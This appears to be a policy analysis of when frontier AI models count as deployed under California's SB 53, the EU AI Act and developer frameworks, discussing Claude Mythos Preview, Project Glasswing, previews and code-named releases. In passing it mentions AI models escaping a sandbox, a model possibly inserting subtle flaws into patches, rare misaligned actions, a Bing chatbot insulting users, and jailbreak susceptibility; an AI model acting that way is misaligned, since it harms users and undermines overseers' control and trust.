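The shorter waits leave little time for testing. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the EU's code of practice, which gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. That is four weeks, twice as long as Anthropic's wait. METR's active work on GPT-5 in 2025 took three weeks. Testers can start on earlier checkpoints while training continues, so the whole assessment need not fit into a 14-day wait, but the final model may behave differently from those checkpoints.

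A wait might also slow AI progress, though perhaps not by much. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how much a wait would delay superintelligence. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. These delays are longer than a single wait, presumably because the wait applies again to each new model. They are still fairly short because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposed wait would not provide that much time.

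The estimate depends on one model of a process that nobody has observed, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the reasoning behind them is more reliable. If the previous model is nearly as good, the developer loses little by making staff use it for two more months. This weakens the objection that a wait would burden research, but also the claim that it would slow a dangerous acceleration. The case for a short wait is stronger if its purpose is to find problems before staff depend on the new model.

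Brinton would let companies use only publicly released models for their own AI research, so release would come before internal research use, the reverse of the usual order. The rule would be simple to check, and outsiders would see each model before it helped to build the next. But it would also give companies a strong reason to release a model before its safeguards against public misuse were ready. A model that helps people attack computer networks might be safe enough for a few supervised researchers to use but not for public release.

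The rule does address a problem with delaying only public release. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that such a delay widens the gap between internal and public models unless the developer also delays development and internal use. If a government made release tests stricter but left staff use alone, more of the important work could happen on models that only the company could see.

The US government's voluntary testing framework may restrict internal use too. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) describes a reported 30-day review during which companies would hold submitted models in high-security environments and log all access. Employees "would be limited from accessing models" during the review, according to an Axios report that Fortune quotes. "Limited" could mean anything from a shorter list of users to a near-total ban.

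### Disclosure of internal use

Disclosure rules would let staff start using a model immediately but require the company to report that use. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed a framework under which companies would disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reports that the framework would give the federal government a closer look at AI's part in that work. The duty would depend on how a model is used, so it would apply whether the model was public, in limited release or known only to staff. This avoids the gap in definitions based on access. But developers now use AI in model development every day, so the duty would in practice be continuous, and its value would depend on how much detail companies had to give and how often.

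Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) went further in September 2026, when it joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other organisations in a letter asking the Senate for mandatory, independent audits. The letter calls for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally". It therefore counts internal use as deployment, but it does not define when internal deployment begins.

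Toh (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover "risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors" as well as public releases. A rule based on the risk of the use would cover an agent that can change training code but not an employee tidying up an email. Someone would still have to decide, before each use began, whether it was risky. If the developer decided, the rule would have much the same weakness as California's undefined term "extensively".

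Conservatives have made a similar case on national security grounds. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* argues that the world's most capable models are available only to AI companies' staff, which leaves a loophole in the government's plans to test and use them. The institute wants companies to disclose models with state-of-the-art capabilities at any stage of development. Under that rule, a company could have to disclose a model before anyone used it for ordinary work.

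A rule triggered by a model's capability would avoid arguments about whether a trial was testing or use, but a "state of the art" threshold is hard to apply because a company cannot know whether its new model is better than one a competitor has kept secret. Comparing the new model with the best public model would be easier, and would still cover the models furthest ahead of what outsiders can examine. The developer would have to test the model early enough to know that it had passed the threshold, so even a rule that only required disclosure would make some of the assessment happen earlier.

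## Limited access: evaluators, trusted testers and partner programmes

A developer can let chosen outsiders use a model without opening it to the public. Such limited access usually has one of three purposes. Outside evaluators study the model, for instance to see whether it could help someone build a weapon. Trusted testers try it so that the developer can improve it. Selected customers use it for their own work. The developer's legal duties can depend on the purpose of the access, which a list of the people who have it doesn't show.

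### Why purpose matters more than numbers

Under California's SB 53, giving outsiders access to a model counts as deployment unless the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The number of outsiders makes no difference. A developer could pay 1,000 people to attack a model's safeguards without deploying it, but would deploy it by letting one hospital use it to write discharge letters.

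This is a sensible rule for deciding when the public should get a report, because customers rely on a model while evaluators mostly produce information about it. But it is a poor measure of danger, since a thousand testers with an unfiltered model could do more damage than the hospital could.

Evaluation is the easiest purpose to classify, because access for this kind of work fits California's exception well. Before releasing Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic gave it to outside groups, including government organisations, to test for risks such as hacking, weapons and loss of control. The UK's AI Security Institute also tested it on a simulated attack on a company network. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, reports that the model completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude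 Opus 4.6.

It is less clear whether the exception covers access given to collect feedback. If testers' complaints lead to more training or better safeguards, the testers are helping to develop the model. But when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, it published comments from customers who had run their own tests with early access, so the trial also served as marketing. A short trial on sample tasks probably still counts as evaluation, but the exception would be harder to apply if a customer built the model into a live product during the trial.

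The EU's definition of placing on the market is based on commercial supply, regardless of purpose, and has no exception for evaluators. Read literally, it could cover giving access to a single evaluator in Germany, since the developer is a business and the evaluator uses the model.

Two other rules make that result unlikely. Under the Blue Guide, a manufacturer does not place a product on the market by handing over a pre-production unit for testing. Article 2(8) of the AI Act also excludes testing before a model reaches the market. The purpose of access therefore matters in the EU too, but only for deciding whether the model is still in development. Neither rule would help a developer whose "evaluator" also used the model for its own paid work.

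### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but decided not to make it generally available, largely because of its hacking ability. In tests, the model had independently found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic instead offered it to organisations that maintain important software, through its Project Glasswing programme.

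Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists launch partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic called the arrangement a "gated research preview", and its terms limited participants to cybersecurity work. They could use the model through Anthropic's API or three cloud services, at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the short pieces of text a model reads and writes). Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, so some partners may have paid little or nothing at first.

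Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model runs to more than 240 pages and was the first the company had published for a model that was not generally available. Anthropic also published a partly redacted report on the risk that the model might act against its developer's intentions.

#### Under California's rule

Mythos Preview was almost certainly deployed as California's SB 53 defines the term, assuming that its training passed the law's compute threshold. Anthropic wrote that it gave the model to partners "to prioritize its use for cyber defense", so the main purpose was use. It also planned to learn from them, but a secondary purpose does not bring the access within the exception, and neither do the credits or the word "research" in the label. The system card covers tests under the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic wrote to comply with SB 53, so the company seems to have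 treated the model as subject to that law.

It is less certain whether the system card came out on time. Anthropic said in its announcement that many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. If they were mainly finding out what it could do, the exception covered those weeks and the card was on time, but if they were already using it to secure their own products, California's transparency report was due when that work began. Anthropic's public account does not make clear which they were doing.

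#### Under Anthropic's own policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covered public and internal deployment but had no category for a model that only partners could use, and it still has none. In the system card, Anthropic cited its rule on releasing a model significantly more capable than earlier ones, and judged that Mythos Preview met that description. So it documented the partner release much as it would have documented a public one.

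*Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a post on an online forum, argues that the discussion was late because, if access for 40 extra organisations was a public deployment, so was the launch partners' access weeks earlier. The post would count any access outside Anthropic as public deployment. One commenter replied that "public" naturally means that members of the general public can use the model, and that Anthropic may have drafted the paragraph in the card when it still planned a general release.

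The commenter's reading fits the ordinary meaning of the word better. But it leaves a large gap, because Anthropic could supply a model to hundreds of companies without triggering the rule on public deployment. The rule on internal use would fill only part of that gap, because the 30 days for publishing an analysis of an internal model began only when Anthropic judged the model risky enough, and the policy set no date for making that judgement. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview since 24 February, after a 24-hour alignment review, the first Anthropic had held before widespread internal use. The post's author thought it unclear whether Anthropic had broken the rule on internal use.

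Anthropic also explained in a footnote to the card that its decision to restrict access did not stem from the policy's requirements. The policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but no separate threshold for hacking. Anthropic could therefore have released the model to everyone without breaking a specific rule about hacking, the ability that worried it most.

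#### Under the EU's rule

The Commission's first public position was that Mythos Preview was not on the Union market. On 17 April, Reuters' *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* (2026) reported the Commission as saying that Anthropic's cybersecurity models were not yet available in the EU. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, added that Anthropic had committed to the EU's code of practice, which includes a duty to assess risks from a service that "may or may not" be offered in Europe. On that view, a company that signs the code can owe the Commission a risk assessment for a model before it places the model on the Union market and triggers the Act's own obligations.

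Laura Caroli, who worked on drafting the Act, told POLITICO that the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic had not released the model on the EU market, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Of the eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe that POLITICO contacted, only Germany's confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic about the model, and that agency had not been able to test it.

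Whether the Commission was right depends on facts that only Anthropic and its partners know. Most of the launch partners were American, but several have engineers in Europe. If a partner's Dublin office could send requests to the model, there is a good argument that Anthropic had supplied it for use on the Union market. Anthropic had not done so if it blocked European access and the partners kept the work in the United States.

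CMS suggests that Anthropic could probably rely on the Act's exclusion for research and testing before a model reaches the market. This seems doubtful, because the partners were using the model to repair their own software and only incidentally testing it for Anthropic. A better defence would be that nobody in the Union had access to the model.

That defence became harder to maintain in June, when Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries. If even one of them was in an EU member state and received the model there, Anthropic had placed the model on the Union market.

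### One model under two access regimes

Two months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported on 9 June that the new model, Claude Fable 5, had safeguards to stop everyday users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. A small group of vetted partners could use Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer of these safeguards.

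Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) again describes one model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, the version with the safeguards. Organisations must apply for Mythos 5.2 through a verification programme for either cybersecurity or the life sciences. Both versions cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, those safeguards redirect flagged requests in most of the company's apps. Cybersecurity requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and biology requests go to Opus 5. A Fable user who asks for help with an attack therefore gets a response from a weaker model, while a vetted Mythos customer may get one from the full model.

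Under California law, Anthropic deployed the model both when it released Fable 5.2 to the public and when it supplied Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations. One transparency report can probably cover both. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, describes them as two configurations of a single model. Mythos would need a separate report only if it were a new model or a "substantially modified version" of Fable. Mythos is probably neither, because removing filters that sit outside the model doesn't change its weights. But the definition of an AI model given on Counsel Stack begins with "an engineered or machine-based system", and a regulator could argue that the filters are part of that system.

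Under EU law, once Anthropic makes Fable available in the Union, it has placed the model underlying both Fable and Mythos on the market, however few people can use Mythos. Mythos customers still matter to the risk assessment, because assessing Fable alone would mean assuming safeguards that some users don't have.

Euronews (2026) reported that on Friday 12 June the Trump administration banned foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which forced Anthropic to cut off all users outside the United States. If Europeans had been able to use Fable 5 since its launch on the Tuesday, Anthropic had already placed it on the Union market, because the EU definition applies when a model is first made available. Ending access three days later would not undo that. According to the model history in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company later restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations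 with the government's approval.

Anthropic's policy requires its Risk Reports to cover every publicly deployed model, and Fable 5.2 is publicly deployed on any reading of that term. Mythos 5.2 is the same model, so the gap in coverage that Mythos Preview exposed mostly disappears. It would reopen if Anthropic again gave partners a model with no public counterpart.

OpenAI's trusted-access programmes for cybersecurity similarly let vetted security specialists use abilities that OpenAI restricts for everyone else. Anthropic's benchmark table for Mythos 5.2 includes one such specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber. Under California law, supplying it to defenders for their own work is deployment. If OpenAI trained the cyber version further, rather than only loosening its filters, that version might also need its own transparency report as a substantial modification. Under EU rules, the cyber version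 would normally remain part of the original model's lifecycle.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is clearer than Anthropic's policy about vetted customers. It refers to "external deployment", which includes giving a vetted bank access as well as anonymous users. A model with High hacking ability therefore needs safeguards against misuse before the bank can use it, though vetting the bank can be one of them.

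| Case | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act | Developer's own framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators before release | Not deployed | Probably not on the market | Anthropic's has no category for it |
| Mythos Preview for partners | Deployed, once partners were mainly using it | On the market if any partner received it in the Union | Disputed; Anthropic published an analysis as if for a release |
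| Fable 5.2 | Deployed | On the market if available in the Union | Publicly deployed |
| Mythos 5.2 | Deployed | Same status as Fable 5.2 | Covered as the same model |
| OpenAI's cyber models for vetted defenders | Deployed | On the market if the model, or any version of it, is available in the Union | External deployment |

### When partners both test and use a model

Suppose a software company gets early access to an unreleased model. Every Friday it sends the model's developer a list of faults, which the developer uses to train the next checkpoint. The rest of the week, the company uses the model to write code that it ships to customers.

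Under California's SB 53, the answer depends on the developer's primary purpose in making the model available. The contract is the natural place to start. It would support the exception if it forbids the company to use the output in its products, ends when the testing does and requires detailed reports. Conduct should matter too. The developer would have trouble arguing that it provided the model mainly for testing if it knows that the company ships the code every week, whatever the contract calls the company.

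Payment is useful but inconclusive evidence of whether someone with limited access is a tester or a customer. Developers usually pay evaluators, while customers usually pay developers. Free credits are ambiguous, since a developer might give them to a tester in return for work or to a customer in the hope of later sales.

The purpose can also change. If a company tests a model in March and starts using it to ship code in April, the sensible deployment date is in April, when use becomes the main purpose, and the developer should publish its report by then. A developer that wants to stay within the exception has to keep checking what its testers are doing.

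In the EU, the same company would probably count as a customer from the first day it used the model commercially in the Union, even if it spent most of its time testing, because the definition of "making available" has no "primary purpose" test. The developer would have to argue that the whole arrangement was testing of an unfinished model, which is difficult when the code is already in a product.

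A public body can also have mixed purposes. Il Sole 24 Ore reported plans for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to receive secure access to Mythos. If ENISA studied the model's abilities, that would be evaluation. If it then searched the EU institutions' own software for flaws, it would be using the model, and Anthropic might have placed the model on the Union market by helping the agency examine it. The Commission would have reason to avoid that result, which would discourage developers from giving regulators access.

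Another mixed case arises when partners build a restricted model into products. In August 2026, Anthropic began using Mythos 5 to run scans in Claude Security, its tool for finding flaws in code, and started working with partners on similar products. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that users of these products receive a specific output, such as a suggested patch, but cannot prompt the model themselves.

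This is a real safety measure, because an attacker can't ask such a tool for a working exploit, but the arrangement still counts as deployment. SB 53 covers giving a third party a model to combine with other software, as the partners do. The Commission likewise treats a model as placed on the market when the developer sells it inside an app. Although each user gets only narrow access, total access can be wide because every customer of the security product benefits from the model.

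### Models only for governments

Under SB 53, a developer that supplies a model only to a defence ministry has deployed it, unless the ministry is mainly testing the model. A conflicting federal contract can override the developer's duty to publish.

SB 53 also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. A large developer that supplied a model for a lawful military cyber operation could therefore publish a transparency report without assessing the risk of that operation. The developer would find it harder to leave out the risk of the same model escaping its operators' control, since an escape is not obviously a lawful government activity.

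Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems that are placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor does the work. Police work is not a national security purpose, so an intelligence agency's system would come under the Act if the agency lent it to detectives investigating burglaries.

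The exclusion also refers to systems and doesn't mention general-purpose models. If a developer sells a model to a European army and the army builds a targeting system on it, the developer can say that the Act does not cover the system. It is less clear whether the developer still has a model provider's duties. Under a literal reading of the Act it does, because it has supplied a model commercially on the Union market. A court might avoid that result, since the Act preserves member states' powers over national security and it would be odd to exclude the weapon while regulating the model inside it. The developer would have a much weaker argument against those duties if it sold the same model to a hospital.

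Anthropic's policy has no category for a government-only model, though Anthropic expects that the misalignment risks it describes may one day apply to AI systems "deployed within government". A model that only an army could use would not be publicly deployed in the ordinary sense, so the policy would cover it only if Anthropic's staff also used it and it met the conditions for internal models.

### The case for releasing to a few first

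The main argument for limited access is that it gives defenders a head start. A model that finds software flaws is useful both to the people who fix them and to the people who exploit them. If both groups get it on the same day, attackers may act before maintainers can write and distribute patches. By June 2026, Project Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. That figure counts flaws found rather than fixed, so it is a better measure of the partners' workload than of how much safer the software had become.

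The head start is also short. Mythos Preview's partners had about two months before Fable 5 came out, though Fable's safeguards extended their advantage. CMS mentions fears that models with downloadable weights could match Mythos within six months. Limited access therefore helps most if the first users can act quickly and maintain software that many other people depend on, and Anthropic's choice of partners suits that purpose.

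Limited access also lets a developer improve its safeguards while few people have the model. Anthropic used what it learned from Mythos Preview to prepare later releases. But a small group of security firms can't find every problem. After Fable 5's launch, Anthropic had to change its biology safeguards because they blocked too many harmless requests. Partners who could use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity were unlikely to discover this problem.

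Vetting can also replace some technical safeguards. In 2024, Anthropic proposed a tiered access system in which it would judge partners on their trustworthiness and on whether their use was beneficial. A hospital's security team may need to see how an attack works, but a filter designed for the general public would block that information.

### The case against treating it as less than deployment

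Limited access can affect people who never use the model. Project Glasswing's partners make operating systems, browsers, cloud services and network equipment. If the model inserted a subtle flaw in a patch, the flaw could reach millions of computers. In the system card, Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but warned that its rare misaligned actions could be "very concerning" because it was so capable. Partners can reduce this risk by having people review every patch, as Anthropic requires in Claude Security, but the rules should still cover the release.

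Limited access also raises a problem of accountability. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, told POLITICO he found it deeply concerning that technology companies, not regulators, were deciding how to handle these risks. Britain was better informed than the EU about Mythos Preview, but Tech Policy Press points out that the British approach relies on developers' goodwill. The EU had a law, but the Commission said it could not apply it because the model was not on the EU market. In The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, Regnier described four or five meetings with Anthropic, which had still not given the EU access.

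Anthropic published more about Mythos Preview than many companies publish about models they sell to everyone, which weakens the complaint about this model. But another developer may disclose less, and a partner programme tends to attract less scrutiny than a public release, because independent researchers can't try the model and the partners may have signed confidentiality agreements.

A more serious reply is that heavier duties could backfire. If supplying a model to 50 defenders carried the same duties as releasing it publicly, a developer might keep the model for its own staff. The defenders would lose their head start, and outsiders would know even less. This is a good argument against requiring the same safeguards for vetted partners as for the public, but a much weaker one against requiring a report, which costs little compared with training the model and can leave out dangerous details.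 California already requires a report when partners are mainly using a model, and Anthropic went ahead with Project Glasswing while that law was in force.

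## Research previews, experimental models and API launches

Calling a release a preview, a beta or an experiment usually warns customers that the developer may change the model without notice, limit its use or withdraw it. The label does not indicate how many people have access. In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot built with OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine and called the launch a "limited preview". According to Fortune (2023), everyone could immediately try a limited number of queries, and Microsoft expected the technology to reach millions of users within weeks. Anthropic also used "preview" in the name of Claude Mythos Preview, which only chosen organisations could use.

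The same model can have several labels. The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* reports that xAI was offering its Grok 4.20 model as a "beta" in three API versions by mid-March 2026. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, describes the model as publicly available in the company's apps. Google Cloud's *Grok 4.20* page lists it as "GA" (general availability), with a release date of 14 April. The GA label describes what Google's cloud customers can expect from Google. By then, other developers had been using the model through xAI's own API for about a month.

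### Whether a label has legal effect

None of the main laws makes an exception for previews. The test under California's SB 53 is whether a third party can use the model and for what primary purpose. Under the EU AI Act, it is whether a company supplies the model commercially in the Union, and under China's Interim Measures, whether the public can use the service. Anthropic's policy refers to "publicly deployed" models and OpenAI's to "external deployment", and both phrases also fit a preview that anyone can join.

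A developer might cite the label "research preview" as evidence that a release's primary purpose was to evaluate the model, which would bring the release within California's exception. This argument is weak when the preview is open to everyone, because developers also study how people use their finished products. If learning from users were enough to qualify, almost no release would count as deployment. A court would probably give more weight to what users were doing with the model, and whether they knew they were testing it, than to the label.

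Labelling a release as a beta can lead to more paperwork in California, because the beta needs a transparency report and a heavily retrained final version may need another.

### The Bing test in India

Microsoft says that it and OpenAI established the processes of a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021, years before any of these laws existed. Models above certain levels of ability needed a review before "their first release or downstream deployment".

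In 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of Bing on users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, later said that some OpenAI employees believed it contained an unreleased version of GPT-4, and that he had been told Microsoft did not have the board's approval. Roose (2024) reported the claim in the New York Times, along with Microsoft's response. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, first said that the tests had not used any OpenAI model. After the article came out, he confirmed that Bing had run "a small flight", a trial on some of its users, which mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. The board had not reviewed the trial beforehand, but gave approval later.

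The trial had visible problems. Semafor found posts from the time on a Microsoft forum, including one from a user whom the chatbot had called "irrelevant and doomed". Another user wanted Microsoft to remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative answering on the forum did not seem to know what the users were talking about.

Kokotajlo said that the safety board learned of the tests through reports of Bing's strange behaviour and did nothing to stop a wider launch. OpenAI's board of directors may have known even less. *OpenAI #16*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a New Yorker article in which an employee asks Tasha McCauley, one of the directors, whether she knows about "the breach" in India. Sam Altman had not mentioned it in many hours of briefings.

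Microsoft could have argued that a small trial was not a "first release", but it would have been harder to deny that it was a "downstream deployment", because Microsoft had built the model into a product and shown its answers to people outside both companies. In his second statement, as Roose quotes it, Shaw does not claim that the trial was too small to need a review.

The trial would be hard to classify under SB 53. It looks like evaluation because it was small and temporary, and because companies often mix a new model's results into an existing service to compare the two. But the users had come to search the web, and the exchange on the forum suggests that Microsoft had not organised the trial well enough to learn from their complaints.

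The Bing preview launched in February 2023 is easier to classify. On the day OpenAI announced GPT-4, Microsoft confirmed that the preview had been running an early version of it for five weeks, as GeekWire reported. The public had been using the model before OpenAI announced it. If SB 53 had applied, OpenAI would have had to publish its transparency report by the start of the preview, rather than with the announcement.

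### Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1

Two launches in the spring of 2025 tested the voluntary promises that came before SB 53. Google argued that its model was not finished, and OpenAI argued that its model was not powerful enough to need a report.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental free for anyone to use on 25 March 2025 and published nothing about safety testing. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the company had not published a model card (a safety report) because it considered the release "experimental", according to a timeline in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development.

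Critics told Fortune (2025) that this broke promises Google had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google later published a six-page model card and said it was "inaccurate" to suggest that it had broken its commitments. It planned to publish a longer technical report when the final version became fully available. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, criticised the delay and the "meager" detail in the card, according to Fortune.

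On 29 August, Fortune (2025) reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 summit. Google and the other signatories had promised to "publicly report" their models' capabilities and risk assessments. The quoted words set no deadline, so Google could say it had reported, just later than its critics wanted. The commitments were voluntary and set no penalty for breaking them.

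Google's approach is defensible because test results for an experimental model may not describe the final one, and a developer that has to write a full report on every trial version may offer fewer of them. But people could already misuse the experimental version, and a developer can publish a short, dated card and update it later. Google also weakened the argument by publishing the six-page card without waiting for the final version.

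OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, at first only through its API. A spokesperson said the model would not get its own system card because it was "not a frontier model" (TechCrunch, *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025).

Outsiders tested it instead. SplxAI, a company that looks for weaknesses in AI systems, found that GPT-4.1 was three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow intentional misuse, CyberScoop reported. When OpenAI later added the model to ChatGPT, VentureBeat reported that it scored 0.96 for resisting attacks written by people but only 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic test of resistance to attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Both o3 and the small GPT-4o-mini did better on StrongReject. These results show that a model can have new weaknesses without being the most capable one available, though they do not show that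 GPT-4.1 could cause a catastrophe.

Google's explanation that its model was experimental would probably fail under SB 53, which has no exception for experimental releases. OpenAI's explanation that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model might succeed, because the law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Neither company has published how many operations it used to train its model. Developers can no longer choose their own definition of "frontier", but they can still release a model below the threshold without a transparency report, even if it does badly in outside tests. The EU's threshold for general-purpose models is far lower, so OpenAI's argument would at most keep GPT-4.1 out of the EU's stricter category for systemic risk.

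### Disputes under California's law in 2026

The first public allegation that a launch had breached SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. It concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in early February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes it as the company's first launch treated as High in cybersecurity, although OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI released the model without the safeguards against misalignment that the company's own framework required at the High level.

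*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the company had no definitive way to measure this kind of autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode did not find the wording ambiguous.

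OpenAI's concession helps its critics because SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework, and OpenAI clarified its own only in the system card released with the model. It could have amended the framework first, as the law allows. But a court might accept a reasonable reading of an unclear promise, particularly if OpenAI had applied the same reading internally before the launch.

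Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework connects these safeguards with large-scale internal deployment. If hundreds of engineers were using GPT-5.3-Codex in January, OpenAI may have needed the safeguards then, before the public launch. Outsiders learned enough to complain only when the system card appeared.

xAI's releases raise a simpler question about timing. The company had released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, as Fortune (2025) reported, and published one later. At that time no law required it. The card for Grok 4.20 is dated several weeks after the beta opened. If the model was above the compute threshold, xAI's transparency report was due when the beta began, unless the company had already published the required information somewhere else on its website.

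The company, by then called SpaceXAI, launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Forkast criticised it for publishing no model card, system card or safety benchmarks at launch. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July, six days later. It lists an API, add-ins for Microsoft Office, and Cursor, a coding tool that offered the model to every user. The company planned to add Grok 4.5 to its consumer apps.

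SB 53 does not distinguish between a main release and other releases, though SpaceXAI might have thought of the consumer launch as the main one. A programmer using Cursor and someone chatting with Grok on a phone are both third parties. If the model was above the threshold and SpaceXAI had not published the information elsewhere, the report was six days late. The delay was short, but customers were deciding during those days whether to build on the model.

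In September, the Midas Project made a second allegation against OpenAI, this time over its Astra models. The group claimed that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for "loss of control", and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Outsiders can prove that a document is missing more easily than they could check whether OpenAI had taken certain precautions, which was the issue in the February dispute.

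Neither allegation has led to a public ruling. In February, the California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. On 29 September, it served OpenAI with a subpoena over the Hugging Face break-in, and it said it was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

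California sued OpenAI on 15 November. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the lawsuit alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. That allegation concerns the period before release, when SB 53 imposes the fewest requirements. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported in July that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. A judgment about unsafe testing might do little to clarify what OpenAI had to publish when it launched Codex and Astra.

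### Models under code names

Developers sometimes let the public use a new model before revealing what it is. For two weeks before its launch, GPT-4.1 was available on OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers many companies' models through one API. OpenRouter listed it as "Quasar" and did not name OpenAI. According to Willison, an OpenAI employee accidentally revealed the code name during the launch broadcast, and OpenRouter then confirmed it.

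Code-named models also appear on public comparison sites. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Hiding the names keeps a company's reputation from influencing the votes, which gives developers a good reason to use a code name.

California's exception fits a comparison site fairly well, because visitors' votes evaluate the model and the developer gets little else from offering it there. Some visitors will ask for help with real work and use the answer, but evaluation only has to be the "primary" purpose. The exception is harder to claim if the site also lets visitors choose the code-named model directly and talk to it for as long as they like.

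Offering a code-named model through a marketplace is harder to classify. Customers can connect the model to their own software, send it thousands of requests and ship its output, without voting or reporting anything. The developer may still learn a lot, particularly if it records the requests, and free two-week access under a code name is unusual for a commercial service. But OpenAI also learns from requests to its ordinary API. If customers can use a code-named model exactly as they would use a released one, the better view is that the developer has deployed it.

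Suppose a developer puts an unreleased frontier model on a comparison site on 1 May, offers it on a marketplace on 10 May, and launches it under its real name with a transparency report on 24 May. The comparison site listing is probably evaluation. If the marketplace offering is deployment, the report is two weeks late. To publish on time, the developer would have had to put the report on its own website on 10 May, which would have revealed whose model it was. The developer could redact trade secrets from the report, but would have difficulty arguing that its name is a trade secret.

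The developer could avoid this by making the marketplace trial look more like a test. It could tell users that they are testing an unreleased model, limit how much each can use it, forbid use in finished products and ask for feedback. But each condition would make the trial less realistic, and the developer largely wants to observe realistic use.

In the EU, the purpose of the trial would matter less. The Act's definition of "making available" includes free supply, so the developer would have to argue that the model was still in testing. That argument is plausible for blind comparisons but much less so for an API that businesses in the EU can build on. If the model came from the same pre-training run as one already on the market, the trial would not count as placing a new model on the market.

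Quasar probably raised none of these problems, because in April 2025 SB 53 was still a bill and the EU's duties for general-purpose models did not yet apply.

### Apps, APIs and downloadable weights

Launching an app, opening an API and publishing weights all make a model available, but they leave different evidence of when that happened. An app is easy to notice, but its users may not know which model it uses. Microsoft ran GPT-4 in Bing for five weeks before confirming it, and a developer can replace the model behind a chatbot without changing the product's name. The app's launch and the model's deployment may therefore be months apart.

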